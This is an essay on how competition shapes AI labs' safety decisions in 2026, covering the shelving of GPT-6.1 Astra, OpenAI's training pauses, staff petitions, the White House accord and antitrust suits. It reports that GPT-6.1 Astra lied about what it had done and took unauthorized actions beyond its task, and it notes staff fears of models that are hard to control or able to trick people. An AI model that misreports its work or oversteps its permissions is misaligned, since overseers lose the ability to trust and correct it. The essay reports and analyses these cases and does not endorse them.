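On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model didn't follow instructions closely enough and was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done. It also used outside tools and took actions beyond its task without asking, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026).

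Part of the difficulty was that the model had become more persistent in completing its tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that improvement against unauthorized behaviour, according to Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. Persistence is much of what customers want from an agent, so OpenAI gave up a selling point by delaying the model. But it had released GPT-6 Astra that same month, so it still had a new flagship to sell.

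The decision was hardest to maintain in October, when Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon and took first place on a benchmark index. OpenAI had an unreleased model that it expected to be a major improvement, but apparently it still didn't release it. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI is therefore known to have given up one planned upgrade and gone a month or two without a replacement. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how many customers it lost as a result.

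### Danger came first each time

| Decision | Trigger | What stopped | How long | What rivals did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos | A jump in hacking ability, found before release | General release | 9 weeks, until a similar model with safeguards | OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 |
| OpenAI's first pause | A security incident, and then evidence about Astra | Some reinforcement learning and research use of models | 2 weeks; the largest run stayed on hold for longer | Anthropic said it didn't need to pause |
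| OpenAI's second pause | Another security incident | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | 11 days | No joint pause |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | One release | Until GPT-6.2 Astra in November | Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon |

In all four cases, the lab had learned something alarming about its own models. None of the decisions followed a drop in competition, and OpenAI made three of them during a price war. Clear evidence of danger can therefore outweigh competitive pressure, at least for a few weeks.

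These cases can't show what the labs would have done without rivals. OpenAI might have paused for longer, or it might have had better security in the first place. The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives brushed aside internal warnings months before the Hugging Face attack. According to the newspaper's account of company emails, relayed by Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the executives had asked for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. If that is right, rushing helped cause the incident that later forced OpenAI to slow down. Microsoft's 2002 security push also came after the damage was done.

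Anthropic learned what Mythos could do, and OpenAI learned how GPT-6.1 Astra behaved, before releasing them. A lab that shortens its tests under pressure will make fewer such discoveries and so have fewer reasons to delay. It could seem calm and confident mainly because it hasn't tested thoroughly. An attack on another company is much harder to overlook, but by then the harm has already been done.

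Governments can also slow a release. In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to slow the release of GPT-5.6 and wanted to approve access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). That same month, an executive order had revived voluntary federal reviews of models before release, which Senator Mark Warner welcomed while criticizing the administration for dismantling something similar in its first year (O'Brien, 2026). The staggered release is weaker evidence of OpenAI's own caution than the other cases, because the request came from outside.

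### What can hold a lab back

Staff have unusual power in these companies. According to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), top researchers are so scarce that some have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor said chief executives must put safety first to keep them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had criticized. Researchers also say they helped persuade OpenAI to work with state lawmakers instead of resisting regulation. OpenAI replied that its policy positions ultimately depend on what it sees in its own technology.

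Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left OpenAI without the August pause. That is a guess, but a reasonable one, since several senior safety staff had just left. Competition makes managers want to hurry, but it also gives staff who object more leverage, because rivals are eager to hire anyone who leaves.

Staff influence has limits. In early October, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, and said they had broken the trust it needs to keep its systems safe. At Anthropic, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, and several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns. Public criticism from staff can embarrass a lab, but neither episode shows that staff can stop a training run.

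Customers give a lab another reason to be careful, as in Tsoy's model, because they don't want an agent that hides what it did or acts without permission. GPT-6.1 Astra did both, and OpenAI was about to launch a personal assistant that acts for its users, so shelving the model may have made commercial sense even apart from any risk of catastrophe. Customers put less pressure on a lab to reduce dangers inside it, because few of them would notice if OpenAI trained its next model on badly secured machines, unless the model attacked someone.

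Legal claims make such attacks more expensive. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident, in which the plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. *Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models* (Farrell, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI as a "public nuisance" in November. That suit came too late to explain the pauses, though OpenAI's lawyers could have foreseen legal trouble in July. Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

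Investors in a planned share sale want growth, which favours quick releases, but another public accident just before the listing could be very expensive. In late September, Altman said OpenAI would delay its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, so it could afford to wait. A lab that urgently needed the money from a listing would have less freedom to delay.

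These forces act slowly or after an accident, whereas a rival's release hurts a lab within days. For them to work, staff must already be organized and the lab must have money in the bank when the shock comes. They also depend on what employees and outsiders can see, because people can't resign or sue over a skipped test they don't know about.

### Calls to slow down together

Lab leaders and staff have argued that they can't solve this problem alone. On June 4, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to openly ask for a mechanism that would let the whole world pause AI development together. It disclosed that its models were writing more than 80% of its code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

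That summer, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked Washington to support an international framework that could slow AI development, and said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any lab from slowing down alone. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who signed the petition, compared the expected explosion in AI capability to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language and that he had discussed the need for pacing with the White House.

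Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down, but any lab or country that does so alone risks defeat. OpenAI's pauses suggest that this overstates the risk of short delays, because OpenAI slowed down alone and its rivals didn't take over the market. But a two-week pause is weak evidence of what would happen after a six-month one, and the petition was about slowdowns large enough to matter for the whole field.

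*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also hoped for an industry-wide slowdown. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Pachocki wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. He also thought that people would need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against dangerous AI, but warned that a lab in a hurry could easily use this argument to justify continuing to build.

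Amodei made the best-known appeal to slow down in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Chen (2026) reports in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, endorsed it. Amodei wanted China and other authoritarian governments to take part. Including them answers the objection that American restraint would hand them the lead, but it also makes the plan much harder to carry out.

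The proposals differ in how much they would require now. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a lab should have to produce structured safety documents before it continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, though OpenAI treats that as a long-term aim. Each lab could adopt the documentation rule immediately on its own. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* combines collective action among labs with government measures to change labs' incentives and help them monitor each other. It promised that concrete proposals on pacing would follow.

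Monitoring is the hard part of slowing down. Secrecy makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and a public promise to pace development doesn't remove that secrecy, because training happens out of sight.

### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. The six were Amodei, Brockman, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies should establish for their frontier models:

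- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes the problems

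The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law later.

None of these steps limits how fast a company may build or release models. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal duty and had no announced means of enforcement. Earlier that day, he had promised that the government would not limit AI development (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to.

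Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, defended the light touch, saying companies also need room to innovate in safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that anyone should trust self-policing so much. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on technology and society, said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in "the race dynamics" would reduce the risks. Amodei and Zuckerberg called the accord a start.

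Pascal's objection applies most directly to rivalry shocks. Suppose a rival's release leads managers to launch a model two weeks early. An outside auditor might notice that the controls are failing, and the board's committee would then have to get them fixed. That would help, especially if the auditor has enough time with the model. But the committee is responsible for the same company that is losing customers, and if the controls pass, the accord gives no one grounds to ask for a slower launch.

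### The antitrust objection

American antitrust law deals harshly with competitors that agree to limit what they produce, and a joint slowdown could look like such an agreement. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They claimed that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. Their argument has some force, because such an agreement would make customers wait longer for better models and reduce the pressure on the companies to cut prices.

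The companies' behaviour that summer makes the subscribers' case harder. OpenAI and Anthropic were in a price war, and when OpenAI paused, Anthropic said publicly that it saw no need to. The subscribers would have to prove that the companies had an agreement, and similar opinions about the future of AI aren't one. A private understanding about release dates would be much more troubling than an essay or a petition.

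Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, but Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. Both could be right. Labs can already share findings about dangerous behaviour or agree on how to test for it, but agreeing on when to train the next model carries far more legal risk. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce published antitrust experts' views on the question in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could reassure labs that want to exchange safety information without protecting labs that want to fix prices.

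Smaller companies also complain that the largest labs can shape safety rules that they can afford to follow but newcomers can't. Chen also reported that 26 state attorneys general had urged Congress to pass laws on AI safety and transparency without shielding the leading companies from competition. Lawmakers can reduce that problem by applying the heaviest duties only to large developers, as several states have done. The accord gives the biggest companies regular meetings about standards, and it is unclear how much say anyone else will have in them.

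### Short pauses, and models that stay inside

Critics can fairly object that the pauses were brief and partial. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about three and a half weeks in total, a third of the time between its discovery of the Hugging Face attack and October 1. That is a substantial interruption, but very short compared with the years the Superalignment team thought it would need. OpenAI kept some smaller training runs going during the first pause, and its rivals kept training too. As Axios wrote in August, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

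Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, answered that pacing means labs giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not a fixed delay. By her measure, the second incident counts against the first pause more than its length does, because OpenAI resumed work and then found a gap in its new controls. Freedman expected the length of future pauses to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a lab to verify that its models are aligned.

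In late November, Axios reported on a dispute inside Anthropic and OpenAI over models much more powerful than any the public had used. Its account, which Farrell relayed, drew on more than two dozen sources. Some staff said the models were difficult or even impossible to control in tests. Some wanted to stop training completely, while others believed they could bring the models under control. Many sources thought executives were out of touch with the safety problems and put profit first.

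The sources were anonymous, and people who are worried have more reason to talk to reporters than people who aren't. But if the sources are right, the labs are being cautious about release and much less cautious about development. Competition might encourage that combination. Selling a model that lies to customers does nothing for a lab's reputation, but the lab can still use the model to write code and run experiments for the next one, and it has a reason to continue while its rivals do the same. One researcher worried that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and keeping such a model off the market doesn't protect the staff who work with it every day.
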